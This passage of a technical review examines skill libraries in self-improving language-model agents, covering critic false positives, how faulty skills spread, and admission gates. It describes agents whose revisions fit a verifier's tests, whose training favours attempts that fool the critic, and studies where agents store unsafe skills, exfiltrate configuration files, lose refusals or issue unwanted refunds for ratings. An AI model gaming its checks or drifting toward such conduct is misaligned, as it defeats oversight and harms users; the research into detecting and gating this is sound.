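Suppose a task is beyond the agent, so every attempt fails, and the critic passes each failed attempt with probability 0.1. The chance that it rejects four independent attempts in a row is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The agent therefore stores a faulty skill 34% of the time. With N rounds and a false positive rate a, the chance is

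1 − (1 − a)^N

At the 24% rate of the GPT-4o judge on WebArena, four rounds would give a 67% chance.

In practice a critic's errors are not independent. It may always pass one kind of wrong answer and always reject another. If q, the chance that a failed attempt passes, differs between tasks, the chance of storing a faulty skill becomes 1 minus the average of (1 − q)^N across tasks. In each row below, the average of q is 0.1.

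| How the critic's errors are distributed | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 on every task | 10% | 34% |
| q = 0.2 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 10% | 30% |
| q = 0.5 on a fifth of the tasks, 0 on the rest | 10% | 19% |
| q = 1 on a tenth of the tasks, 0 on the rest | 10% | 10% |

The more consistently a critic repeats its errors, the fewer new false positives retries add, but the harder it is to remove errors by checking again. Requiring the critic to approve the same attempt twice would cut false positives from 10% to 1% if its errors were independent, but would leave them at 10% in the last row.

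The calculation also assumes that later attempts are no more likely to fool the critic than the first. That may be optimistic, because the agent revises its work in response to the critic's objections and may fix only what the critic noticed, leaving the underlying problem in place. If the chance of a false pass rose from 10% in the first round to 15%, 20% and 25% in the next three, the agent would store a faulty skill 54% of the time.

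OpenSkill's score on SocialMaze, a social reasoning benchmark, fell as the limit on revision rounds rose, from 82.7% with up to three rounds to 79.9% with five and 78.0% with ten. Yan and colleagues suggest that the extra rounds made the skills fit the verifier's tests too closely. A version with no verifier scored 80.6%, so the verifier appears to have done more harm than good at ten rounds. These differences are only a few points and come from a single benchmark.

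### Harder tasks get more attempts

More rounds produce more faulty skills and more sound ones. How the faulty share changes depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty.

Consider first a set of equally difficult tasks with independent attempts. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, successful attempts pass at rate t, and failed ones pass at rate a. The chance that a given attempt passes is

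s = pt + (1 − p)a

After N rounds, the agent has stored a skill for a fraction 1 − (1 − s)^N of its tasks. But whichever round a skill passed in, the chance that it is faulty is (1 − p)a / s, the same as for a single attempt. With p = 0.4, t = 0.9 and a = 0.1, the faulty share stays at one in seven, whether the agent has stored 42 skills from 100 tasks after one round or about 89 after four.

Real tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose 50 of the 100 tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, the other 50 are impossible for the agent, and the critic is the same as before. Most of the easy tasks pass in the first round and drop out, so the later rounds consist mainly of impossible ones.

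| Round | New sound skills | New faulty skills | Faulty share of new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5 | 5.5 | 12% |
| 2 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 39% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 76% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 94% |

After four rounds, 27% of the library is faulty, compared with 12% after one, even though the critic hasn't changed and the agent hasn't learned to fool it. Rao and colleagues' results in mathematics fit this pattern. An agent could record the round in which each skill passed and treat late passes with more suspicion.

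### Experiments on resampling

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* observed this effect in programming. It tested language models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using the original tests to decide when to stop retrying and a more thorough set as the reference check. One false positive was a function meant to return the positive numbers in a list. It wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. If an agent had stored this function as a skill, it would have worked until the agent used it on a list containing decimals.

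The share of wrong programs among those that passed rose with the number of attempts. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and the remaining problems were more likely to produce false positives. The increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradual for the Code Llama models, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

They then assigned a penalty to each wrong program. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though making an attempt carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. This applies directly to skill libraries, since a faulty skill that the agent reuses many times could easily do more harm than a sound one does good.

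The paper lists Reflexion, which used unit tests and a language-model judge, among earlier agents with imperfect checkers. The paper's own experiments used tests written by people, and it leaves open how the results would change if a language model wrote them. OpenSkill's 58% false positive rate suggests that model-written tests can be much less reliable.

Iyengar later proved the above result for identical tasks and extended it to tasks of varying difficulty and to judges with correlated errors. He also found that wrong answers from stronger models are more likely to pass. On HumanEval, about 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% for GPT-4o.

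Iyengar's result is compatible with the earlier paper's finding that weaker models produce more false positives. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while the earlier paper measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. As an agent improves, its remaining failures become harder to spot, but there are fewer of them. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass. Of 100 programs, 10 right ones and about 2 wrong ones pass, so about 15% of the passes are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, 90 right ones and 3 wrong ones pass, so only about 3% of the passes are wrong.

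Iyengar also considered how strict a judge should be for a given number of attempts. In a test on repairing real software, agents fixed 32.5% of the problems with a single attempt and no judge. Rejecting attempts that a language-model judge scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and there was no second attempt. His method gave a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more. These results count an unanswered problem as a failure, but a skill library doesn't have to store anything, so a strict threshold makes sense there even for the first attempt.

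### Robot classifiers and language-model critics compared

Robot classifiers usually face much stronger optimization pressure. If a classifier wrongly passes one failing state in a thousand, a policy that visits 20,000 failing states would encounter the error about 20 times, while an agent that makes four failed attempts at a task would have only a 0.4% chance of encountering it.

The detector in MT-Opt passed at most 2% of failed attempts at the task in question, but most critics measured so far make errors far more often. The judges in this section passed between 8% and 60% of failed attempts on ordinary test sets. At those rates, an agent that is honestly trying to do the task can get a failed attempt passed within a few retries, without finding a rare flaw in the critic. If developers also train the agent on the critic's verdicts, training favors attempts that the critic wrongly passes,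 as it does with a robot's classifier, and the critic starts with a higher error rate.

Image classifiers and language-model critics also receive different information. An image classifier receives only images of the scene, so a robot can fool it by blocking the camera or reaching an unfamiliar position, but not by claiming that the job is done. A critic that reads the agent's account can repeat the agent's mistakes, even when the screenshots contradict them. But critics can often read exact information, such as an inventory or an error message.

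Language-model critics encode far more knowledge than classifiers and can judge many more kinds of task. But a classifier is trained on images that people labelled, so it gives the policy outside information, whereas a critic that uses the same model as the agent may add none where the agent is mistaken.

Some roboticists also update their detectors on the failures that policies find, as in VICE and MT-Opt. The critics in Voyager and the web agents use a fixed prompt, so they can pass the same mistake again. Developers can revise a critic between versions, as Rosset's team did through 32 rounds of changes over three weeks, checking each one against human labels. Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained two judges of their own on about 100,000 labelled examples, with a second stage aimed at failed attempts that look like successes. The larger judge passed 14% of failures in OSReward, at a small fraction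 of the cost of the best commercial judges.

Several remedies from robotics should therefore work for language-model critics. Near-miss negatives can be used to test a critic as well as train one. Instead of a half-inserted memory card, a developer could use an attempt that put the right product in the shopping basket but never bought it, a failure that one of the AgentRewardBench judges passed. Active queries apply even more directly, except that a person would check a sample of the skills the critic approved rather than the cases where it was unsure.

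VICE is harder to apply to a language-model critic because it depends on constant retraining, and a critic with a fixed prompt isn't retrained. Adding the agent's recent failures to the prompt as examples would be a rough substitute, but someone would first have to confirm that those attempts had failed.

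## What happens after a faulty skill enters the library?

Once a faulty skill is in the library, its error can spread. A larger program can call the skill, the agent can retrieve it as an example and copy the error, and a language model can rely on it while writing new skills. The agent also records the task as finished, so it has no reason to try again.

### Calls from larger programs

In the earlier example, 6 of the library's 42 skills are faulty. If a new program makes five calls to skills chosen at random, the chance that every call reaches a sound skill is (36/42)⁵, or about 46%. The program therefore calls at least one faulty skill about 54% of the time.

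That figure is an upper bound on how often the stored faults would break the program. A faulty skill usually works on some inputs. For example, a function that mishandles decimals does no harm in a program that only passes it whole numbers. The larger program may also catch the error and try something else, or not need the part of the output that is wrong. If each call to a faulty skill had a 30% chance of breaking the program, the chance of a breakdown over five calls to randomly chosen skills would be about 20%. The bound assumes random choice, so an agent that retrieved faulty skills more often than sound ones could exceed it.

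The risk grows when programs are built in layers. If each of the five skills calls five others, the new program depends on 25 basic skills, and there is a 98% chance that at least one is faulty. With the same 30% breakage rate, the program would fail because of a stored fault about 67% of the time. A gate that tests the middle layer would catch some of these faults first, but only those that show up on the inputs it tries.

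### Copied examples

An agent can reproduce a fault without running the faulty skill. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that store past attempts and retrieve the most similar ones as examples. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each started with 100 to 180 examples, and the researchers compared four rules for adding new ones by measuring success over the whole run.

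| What the agent added | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The language-model gate nearly doubled success on hospital records. On driving, the agent would have done better to add nothing.

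The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's new output resembled the stored output. To measure the harm from copied errors, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving tasks with the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored answer with the correct path. The corrected version succeeded more often from the start. The gap between the two versions then widened under the two looser rules, because the agent was storing new attempts based on bad examples, but closed under the strictest rule. Only the stored answers were changed, so the comparison is good evidence that the errors caused the loss.

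### New skills written from old ones

Deleting a faulty skill may not remove its error from the library. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle called error reproduction. A faulty rule leads the agent to act wrongly, and the agent stores a record of the attempt. A language model later reads that record to extract lessons and writes the same faulty rule again. This can happen even if the model can no longer read the original rule.

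One experiment compared two versions of an agent that writes guidance for a task from records of earlier attempts. One version stored the guidance for later tasks, while the other discarded it after each task and kept only the records. Discarding the guidance gave higher success in all four comparisons. In ALFWorld, a simulated household explored through text, the agent using Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the difference was much smaller, with 96.0% success when the guidance was discarded and 92.7% when it was stored.

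These results show that stored guidance can do more harm than good, especially with a weak model. They don't show how much of the harm came from reproduction, because the agent could also reuse bad guidance directly. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou found that earlier flawed guidance was associated with later flawed guidance, but this association could have other causes, such as a model that makes the same mistake every time. Their method keeps the records of attempts, so errors can still return through those records.

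### Tasks marked as finished

A false positive puts a faulty program in Voyager's library and also stops the agent from writing the sound one it might have found on its next try, because Voyager may retry a task recorded as failed but has no reason to retry one recorded as completed. Voyager may then choose harder tasks that require the missing skill. If those tasks fail, the agent will try to repair the new programs, and nothing in the process directs it back to the faulty one.

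A library that rejects duplicates could make this worse, because a sound program for the same task might look like a copy of the faulty one and be rejected.

### A library with no gate

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Tencent, tracked a skill library as it grew. The agent worked at a command line on tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult jobs that each come with a program to check the result. It attempted the same 50 tasks three times in each of five rounds. After each round, a language model used the attempts and the stored skills to write short new skills. The agent's prompt for the next round included the whole library.

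One version stored every skill, and a second, called Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, stored only those that passed a series of gates. With three hand-written skills and no learning, the agent succeeded 46% of the time.

| Round | Skills, no gate | Success, no gate | Skills, gated | Success, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
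| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

The ungated agent's success rate fell most on the hardest 17 tasks, from 53% in the second round to 35% in the fifth, the same rate as with the three hand-written skills. The gated agent finished at 59% on those tasks.

In the gated version, new skills start in a holding area that the agent can't see. Each one has to pass three checks on its own:

- A fixed program confirms that the skill has the required format.
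- The agent attempts 14 held-out tasks with and without the skill, and the skill passes if the success rate doesn't fall.
- A language model looks for invented facts, unsafe advice and contradictions with the existing skills.

The system then chooses which of the surviving skills to include in the prompt. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the skill that most improves success on the held-out tasks, averaged over three replays, until no remaining skill helps. This step can exclude a pair of skills that are harmless separately but give conflicting advice. All of the gates measure a skill's effect on other tasks, using Terminal-Bench's checking programs, and none checks whether the attempt behind the skill succeeded.

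Shang and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time:

| Part removed | Success after round 5 | Skills in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37 |
| Format check | 70% | 37 |
| Language-model review | 68% | 40 |
| Joint selection | 64% | 58 |
| Held-out replay | 62% | 45 |

Replaying held-out tasks for each skill made the largest difference, 10 points. It catches skills that read well but make the agent do worse, which a reviewer could easily miss. Joint selection came second, which suggests that some skills conflicted. But 10 points is only five tasks out of 50, so the ranking of the four parts could change in another run.

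### Was the damage permanent?

The researchers next tried to repair the ungated library after its fifth round, when success had fallen 12.3 points from its peak. Removing the eight skills they had identified as the sources of harm recovered 1.7 points. Also removing the descendants of those skills, meaning later skills written under their influence, recovered another 5.0 points but still left success 5.6 points below its peak.

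In one example, the agent stored a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code. The next round produced two more skills based on it, for merging and rebasing. Both stayed in the library after the original was gone, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks.

Shang and colleagues conclude that contamination is structurally irreversible and that skills must therefore be checked before they enter the library. Their claim applies only to deleting skills. Because the model's weights never change, restoring a saved copy of the round-three library would bring back the earlier agent. Even for deletion, the evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion.

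With only 50 tasks, the 95% intervals around each success rate are about 30 points wide. If each task is counted once, the fall from 62% to 50% is about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The final gap of 22 points between the gated and ungated agents is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is much better supported. Running each task three times and using the same tasks throughout should make both comparisons somewhat more precise than these estimates suggest. The rollback figures are the least certain, because 1.7 points is only two or three of the 150 runs.

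Shang and colleagues acknowledge the wide intervals and base their case on the shapes of the two curves, which they argue chance couldn't produce with 50 tasks. Their argument is more plausible for the gated curve than for the ungated one. If all five rounds had the same true success rate and differed only by luck, the measured rates would rise every round, as the gated curve does, in 1 of 120 possible orders. They would rise to a peak and then fall, as the ungated curve does, in 14 of the 120, or about 12%.

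Other self-improving systems show how large this kind of noise can be. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated unchanged versions of several systems that revise their own memory and found that 2% to 11% of answers switched between right and wrong. Depending on the system, 50% to 96% of the accepted improvements were no larger than two standard deviations of this noise.

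The main results also come from the tasks that the agent used to write its skills. On 25 other tasks that Shang and colleagues set aside for testing, the gated library raised success from 32% to 44%, a gain of three tasks. It also raised the success of four other models on these tasks by 8 to 16 percentage points. But Shang and colleagues report no overall score for the ungated library on these tasks, so we can't confirm from them that the ungated library had become harmful.

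Shang and colleagues also compared the two libraries on 200 simpler tasks, each of which needs a single command. Success was 57.5% with the three hand-written skills, 65.5% with the ungated library and 69.0% with the gated one. The ungated library, which had supposedly collapsed, still beat the hand-written skills by eight percentage points. Shang and colleagues suggest that faults matter less on short tasks because the agent uses fewer skills. That may be right, but the result is also consistent with the ungated library being mostly sound and too large to be useful on long tasks.

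Prompt length is a serious rival explanation. By the fifth round the agent had 179 skills in its prompt, and that much text could distract a model even if every skill were sound. Removing descendants shortens the prompt as well as removing faults, so some of the 5.0 recovered points may be unrelated to inheritance. The long prompt that remained could also account for the 5.6 points that didn't return. Removing an equal number of skills at random would have helped separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test. Token counts don't distinguish between them either. Average use per attempt fell from 1.30 million tokens in the third round to 1.19 million in the fifth, probably because attempts became shorter as the prompt grew.

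Fang and colleagues found another way for progress to stall. In the systems they studied, changing a component shared by every question often fixed some answers and broke others. Fixes became rarer after the first few rounds, while breakages continued at about the same rate. A skill that sits in every prompt is also a shared component, so even a correct skill could help with Git tasks and interfere with all other tasks.

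The ungated version had no success detector at all, so the result is weak evidence about a library with an ordinary, imperfect detector. Voyager's critic, for example, makes mistakes but does reject some programs. In the ablation, every version that kept most of its gates finished at or above the ungated version's best round.

The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that an unfiltered library can end up much worse than a filtered one. It also shows that removing the obviously faulty skills may recover little of the lost performance. It is still unclear whether the remaining loss comes from inherited errors, conflicting advice or the number of skills.

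### Why wrong labels hardly hurt FlowEvo

In *FlowEvo*, Ren, Yue and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted an admission gate and found almost no effect. Their agent turns a successful attempt into an executable skill, which it can run directly on a similar task or use to guide a new attempt. They tested it with GPT-4o-mini on 134 ALFWorld tasks in sequence, starting with an empty library.

With correct labels, the agent succeeded on 85.6% of tasks. When the researchers flipped 20% of the pass and fail labels used to admit skills, its success rate fell by 1.7 percentage points (p = 0.227). When they stopped requiring that the original attempt succeed, it fell by 1.5 points (p = 0.125). Neither difference is statistically significant. With three runs whose scores typically varied by two to four points, the experiment could have missed a real loss of a few points, but not one as large as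 the 12-point fall at Tencent.

The flipped labels may have let in fewer faulty skills than the 20% flip rate suggests. If the agent succeeds on 85% of tasks, the faulty-share formula gives a failure share of only about 4% among the attempts that pass the corrupted gate. The share is higher at the start, because the agent succeeded on only 34% of tasks without a library. At that rate, about a third of the passing attempts would be failures. FlowEvo wrote most of its skills early, so the gate probably passed some bad candidates.

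Ren and colleagues say that FlowEvo weeds out faulty skills during later use. It occasionally withholds a skill and compares the agent's success with and without it. In one run, the agent succeeded in 2 of 14 tasks with a skill for moving two objects, and in 1 of 3 without it. The difference exceeded a preset threshold, so FlowEvo stopped using the skill. Three tasks is a very small comparison group, so the same rule could remove a sound skill by chance. Such a mistake does little harm here, because the agent goes back to working out a solution itself.

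This weeding added 5.0 points in a separate test with correct labels. But the researchers didn't repeat the label flip with weeding switched off, so they haven't shown that weeding protected the agent. Other admission checks, such as whether the skill runs and passes its stored tests, may also have helped.

Several differences could reconcile this result with Tencent's:

- FlowEvo removes skills that do badly in use. Tencent's ungated version never removed anything until the researchers stepped in.
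- FlowEvo's library stopped growing at seven templates and 18 examples, so faults had little room to accumulate and the prompt stayed short.
- ALFWorld has only six types of task. In one run the agent directly reused a skill in 101 of 134 tasks, which quickly produces evidence about each one. Terminal-Bench tasks are much more varied.
- FlowEvo retrieves a skill when it fits the task, whereas Tencent's agent read every skill on every task.
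- A program that fails to run gives the agent a clear reason to try something else. Bad written advice may have no such visible effect.

Removing faulty skills later also requires a reliable judgment of how later tasks turned out. ALFWorld provides this because its simulator reports whether the agent reached its goal. Xiong and colleagues tested deletion without such a reliable signal. They used the same judge that had admitted the stored examples to identify those that led to poor results in several later tasks, then deleted them.

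| Judge | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 38.9% → 42.7% | 50.9% → 51.8% | 63.3% → 67.7% |
| Language model | 31.4% → 32.0% | 37.0% → 34.0% | 60.7% → 53.1% |

Deletion helped all three agents when the judge had the right answers, but it hurt two of them when the judge was a language model, apparently because the model sometimes discarded good examples. So FlowEvo's tolerance of bad labels at admission probably wouldn't carry over to an agent that relies solely on the same unreliable critic to judge skills both at admission and afterwards.

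### Ordinary noise in the agent's experience

False verdicts are only one source of faulty skills. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) built RSE-Bench to test the kinds of noise that agents meet in normal use. They added irrelevant advice to instructions, put outdated or near-duplicate files among the evidence, deleted about a quarter of the text from records of attempts, or attached results to the wrong attempts. Every task remained solvable. The agents learned skills under one of these conditions, then faced new tasks without noise while their skill library stayed fixed.

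In tests of three learning methods with two models on six sets of tasks, learning from clean experience raised average success by 2.6 to 6.5 points. Learning from noisy experience kept only 25.5% to 42.1% of that gain, depending on the type of noise, and misleading evidence did the most damage.

The wrongly attached results are the closest parallel to a faulty success detector. With them, the agent kept a little over a third of the clean gain, although the mix-ups were fairly rare. In the two cases where Yu and colleagues counted them, they affected 21% and 15% of the attempts that the agent learned from, and some of those attempts would still have received the right verdict by coincidence. FlowEvo lost a much smaller share of its clean gain at a similar error rate, but that gain was roughly 50 points, compared with an average of under five in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

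The harm can grow with further learning. On spreadsheet tasks, one method improved from 85.0% to 90.0% over three passes through clean experience, but fell from 76.3% to 73.8% with noisy experience. In one case, an agent had learned from noisy experience to misread rows that were already filled in, and it overwrote the formula for a total on a task it would otherwise have got right. Using a stronger model, GPT-5.5, cut the largest loss on these tasks from 15.8 points to 6.3, so better models seem to filter out only some of the noise.

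### Successful attempts that store unsafe procedures

A success detector can judge an attempt correctly and still admit a harmful skill. Suppose a user has an agent write a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when someone works with the code, and the hook sends local configuration files to an outside address. The hook works, so the attempt passes. Many tasks later, someone wants only the standard hooks for a new copy of the code. The agent reuses the saved skill and sends out that person's private settings too.

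In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built this example into a larger test. Agents worked through sequences of 18 tasks, half malicious and half harmless, while storing skills. The researchers then erased everything except the library and gave the agents three new harmless tasks. Any harm on those tasks beyond what an agent without the library caused had to come from a stored skill.

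Of the 21 combinations of agent and learning method tested, all stored unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in the new session. The counts fall because a bad skill does nothing until the agent retrieves and follows it. One method produced very general unsafe skills that its agent never retrieved, so they did no harm. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

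Learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, but it also made agents complete more of the malicious tasks in 17. Usefulness was therefore a poor guide to safety, and a gate that measured only task success would have favoured many of the skills that helped agents complete malicious tasks.

Mao and colleagues reduced harm by checking skills at two stages. They used a language model to cut unsafe steps when the agent wrote a skill, then tracked each skill in use and retired those linked to harm. For one agent, the rate of harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. Without the retirement step, the agent retrieved unsafe skills twice as often. The full system also lowered success on the harmless tasks from 53.3% to 40.7%, because it sometimes cut steps the agent needed. A gentler version kept success at 52.0% with harm at 5.3%.

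This kind of drift can happen without an attacker. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent collect strategies from ordinary software repairs. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any stored strategies, and 54.4% afterwards. In another test, agents that made their own tools created and reused insecure ones in more than 76% of cases. The paper also describes a customer-service agent that learns from its records that refunds earn good ratings, and starts offering them to people who never wanted one. If the gate treats a good rating as success, it will count each of those refunds as evidence that the skill works.

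### When new sound skills become rare

Faults can accumulate in a library even if the detector's error rates and the agent's competence stay the same. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, call this the contamination trap and prove it for a general model of systems that generate candidates, check them, keep those that pass and learn from the results.

At first an agent finds many sound skills that its library lacks. Later, most of its sound candidates repeat something it already has. Those add nothing, while a faulty candidate that gets through still adds a fault. Let M be the fraction of candidates that are both sound and new, and U the fraction that are faulty. As before, t is the rate at which sound candidates pass and a the false positive rate. When M is small enough that the same new skill rarely turns up twice in one batch, the faulty share of what the library gains is approximately

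aU / (tM + aU)

This is the earlier faulty-share formula without the repeats. Throughout the table, 60% of candidates are faulty, and the detector passes 90% of sound candidates and 10% of faulty ones. The last column gives the false positive rate that would keep the faulty share at one in seven.

| Candidates that are sound and new | Faulty share of additions | False positive rate needed |
|---|---|---|
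| 40% | 14% | 10% |
| 10% | 40% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 87% | 0.25% |

The agent succeeds on 40% of its attempts in every row, so neither its success rate nor the detector's accuracy shows how clean the library is. To keep the library equally clean, the false positive rate has to fall in proportion to M.

The formula counts every faulty admission, including repeats of the same fault. A library that removes duplicates would accumulate faulty skills more slowly than the table suggests, particularly if the agent tends to fail in the same way. Moving on to new kinds of task can also keep M from shrinking, although harder tasks usually bring more failures.

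Avestimehr and colleagues add that a faulty item that passes once can become more likely to appear again, because the system in their model retrains on what it has accepted. They prove that tying each round of training to a fixed starting distribution limits this drift, but it doesn't remove the faults already stored. An agent whose weights never change isn't retrained, but the skills and records in its prompt can have a similar effect.

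The trap may also explain part of the Tencent result. The ungated agent worked on the same 50 tasks in every round, and its library grew by 33 to 38 skills each time, while the gated library never grew by more than 10 in a round. If the useful lessons in those tasks ran out after two or three rounds, the later additions would have been mostly redundant or wrong, even if no skill had inherited an error from another.

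## Which admission tests keep faulty skills out, and at what cost?

As sound new skills become rarer, a gate has to pass a smaller share of faulty ones to keep the library equally clean. The obvious response is a stricter test, but a strict test can still check the wrong thing. There are three different claims a gate can test:

- The attempt behind the skill succeeded.
- The skill works again on fresh cases.
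- The agent does better with the skill than without it.

Suppose an agent has to total the sales in a spreadsheet. It adds up the fourth column, gets the right answer, and stores "add up the fourth column" as a skill. The skill fails on the next spreadsheet because the sales are in the fifth column. The agent then rewrites the skill to look for a column headed "Sales", and the new version works every time. But if the agent would have found that column without the skill, the skill only adds text to its prompt.

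Real libraries show the same gap between skills that work and skills that help. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built 286 skills from scientific software, databases and papers in *SKILLFOUNDRY*. Every skill they kept had passed tests that it ran and gave stable outputs on artificial data. They call this a screening step, not final evidence of usefulness, so they also compared a coding agent with and without the library on six scientific datasets. Average accuracy rose from 61.2% to 66.7%, with gains on five datasets and no change on the sixth. The agent's code ran without errors in both conditions, so checking for errors would have missed the improvement. The gains were small in absolute terms, and on three of the datasets they correspond to one or two extra tasks each.

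A model can score higher with a skill whose content is wrong. Chettupalli and Dingari wrote a deliberately harmful mathematics skill full of false shortcuts, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, scored 5.7 points higher with it over 600 questions. The model hit its length limit in 35% of its answers without the skill and in 1% with it. The gain could be due to chance, and their gate did not admit the skill.

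### What each kind of test can detect

Li classifies admission tests by their form, when they run, what resources they need and which defects they cover. The table adapts four of these categories. Held-out replay is closest to what Li calls rollback validation.

| Test | Li's cost rating | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution and unit tests | High | Crashes and wrong outputs on the chosen inputs | Failures on inputs nobody tried |
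| Critic review | Medium | Vague instructions, misread tasks, unsafe advice | Errors the critic shares, and skills written to please it |
| Held-out replay | Medium | Worse performance on other tasks | Harm outside the replayed tasks |
| Provisional entry with later removal | Low | Harm in real use | Harm done before enough evidence accumulates |

The cost ratings are rough. SkillCraft's fixed rules are a form of execution test that takes very little compute. Li's other categories are votes by several judges, audits of the links between skills, and security checks.

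Many systems combine these tests in stages, admitting a new skill on trial and later promoting or removing it. The trial has to include enough tasks to distinguish a real drop in success from chance. Li describes PSN, a system that reorganises skills that call one another and reverses a change if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. If each task is a pass or a fail, and the agent passed all three before, a single failure triggers the reversal. An agent that normally succeeds 90% of the time would fail at least one of three tasks 27% of the time, so the rule would often reverse harmless changes. A change that cut success to 60% would still survive 22% of the time.

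### How many faulty skills must a gate reject?

A developer can measure a gate's false positive rate by giving it skills already known to be faulty. A perfect record on a few of them proves little. If the gate really passes 5% of faulty skills, the chance that it rejects n independent ones in a row is

0.95^n

A gate that passes 5% of faulty skills has a 36% chance of rejecting all the faulty skills in a test of 20. That chance first drops below 5% at 59 skills, where it is 4.8%. A gate therefore has to reject all of about 59 independent faulty skills to show, with 95% confidence, that it passes at most 5% of such skills. If it passes one, the test needs 93 skills in total to support the same claim.

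To show that a gate admits at most 1% of faulty candidates, testers need to see it reject 299 of them without a mistake. Showing a rate of 0.25%, which was needed in the earlier example where only 1% of candidates were sound and new, requires about 1,200. The gate in *Skill-as-Pseudocode* had a rate of 2.2%, but it was tested on 90 faulty candidates, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

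The calculation assumes that the faulty skills are independent and resemble those the agent produces, including near misses. Testing the gate on fifty-nine rewordings of one bad skill provides little more evidence than testing it once. The gate also needs a separate test on sound skills to measure how many it wrongly rejects.

### Repeated looks and resubmission

Resubmitting a rejected skill gives it more chances to pass by mistake, just as retrying until a critic approves does. If each test has an independent 5% chance of passing a useless skill, the earlier retry formula puts the chance of admitting that skill within k submissions at 1 − 0.95^k.

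| Submissions | Chance that a useless skill gets in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

Checking the results while a test is still running also lets more useless skills through. In simulations by Chettupalli and Dingari, an ordinary significance test with a fixed number of cases passed about 5% of useless skills, as intended. Repeating the test after every new case and stopping at the first positive result raised that to between 20% and 34.5%.

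Their certification method, published in November 2026, allows both early stopping and resubmission. It works as follows:

1. The registry records a digital fingerprint of the skill. Only afterwards does it generate the exam questions, using a secret number and a public random value that did not exist when the author submitted the skill. The author therefore can't write a skill around the questions.
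2. The agent attempts each question with and without the skill, during the same period and in random order.
3. A running score summarises the evidence that the skill helps.
4. The registry admits the skill if the score reaches a threshold. It rejects the skill if a second score shows that any benefit is probably below five percentage points, or if the exam reaches its maximum length.
5. Each later version of the same skill faces a higher threshold.

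The running score is like the money of a gambler who bets that the skill helps. It starts at 1. For question i, let D be 1 if the agent succeeds only with the skill, −1 if it succeeds only without it, and 0 if the two results match. The score is then multiplied by

1 + λD/2

where λ is the size of the bet, fixed before the result is known. With λ = 0.5, each win multiplies the score by 1.25 and each loss by 0.75. Fourteen straight wins bring it to 22.7, above the threshold of 20 for a single exam with a 5% error rate. Twenty wins and four losses bring it to 27.4. Ties leave it unchanged. (The recommended version of the gate averages over many bet sizes.)

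If the skill is useless, wins are no more likely than losses, so the score doesn't grow on average. By a standard result called Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. This limit holds for the whole exam, so the registry can check the score after each question without raising the error rate.

For resubmissions, the method divides the 5% among all possible attempts. The first gets 2.19%, the second 0.72% and the third 0.38%, and the total never exceeds 5%. The threshold is one divided by the attempt's share, so it rises from about 46 to 139 to 265. In simulations, this lowered a useless skill's chance of getting in within 20 submissions from the 42.4% mentioned earlier to 2.4%. The 42.4% is below the 64% in the table because each exam passed only about 2.7% of useless skills. The protection depends on recognising resubmissions, so an author could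 avoid it by returning under a new identity.

Chettupalli and Dingari also ran the gate with real models. With Claude Haiku 5.5, it took 28 and 52 questions to admit the two skills they had written to help. It rejected a skill containing the answers to 300 public example questions, because the exam used new questions. They then tested three published mathematics skills on questions from a Google DeepMind generator. All three lowered Haiku's score, by 5 to 19 points, and the gate rejected them.

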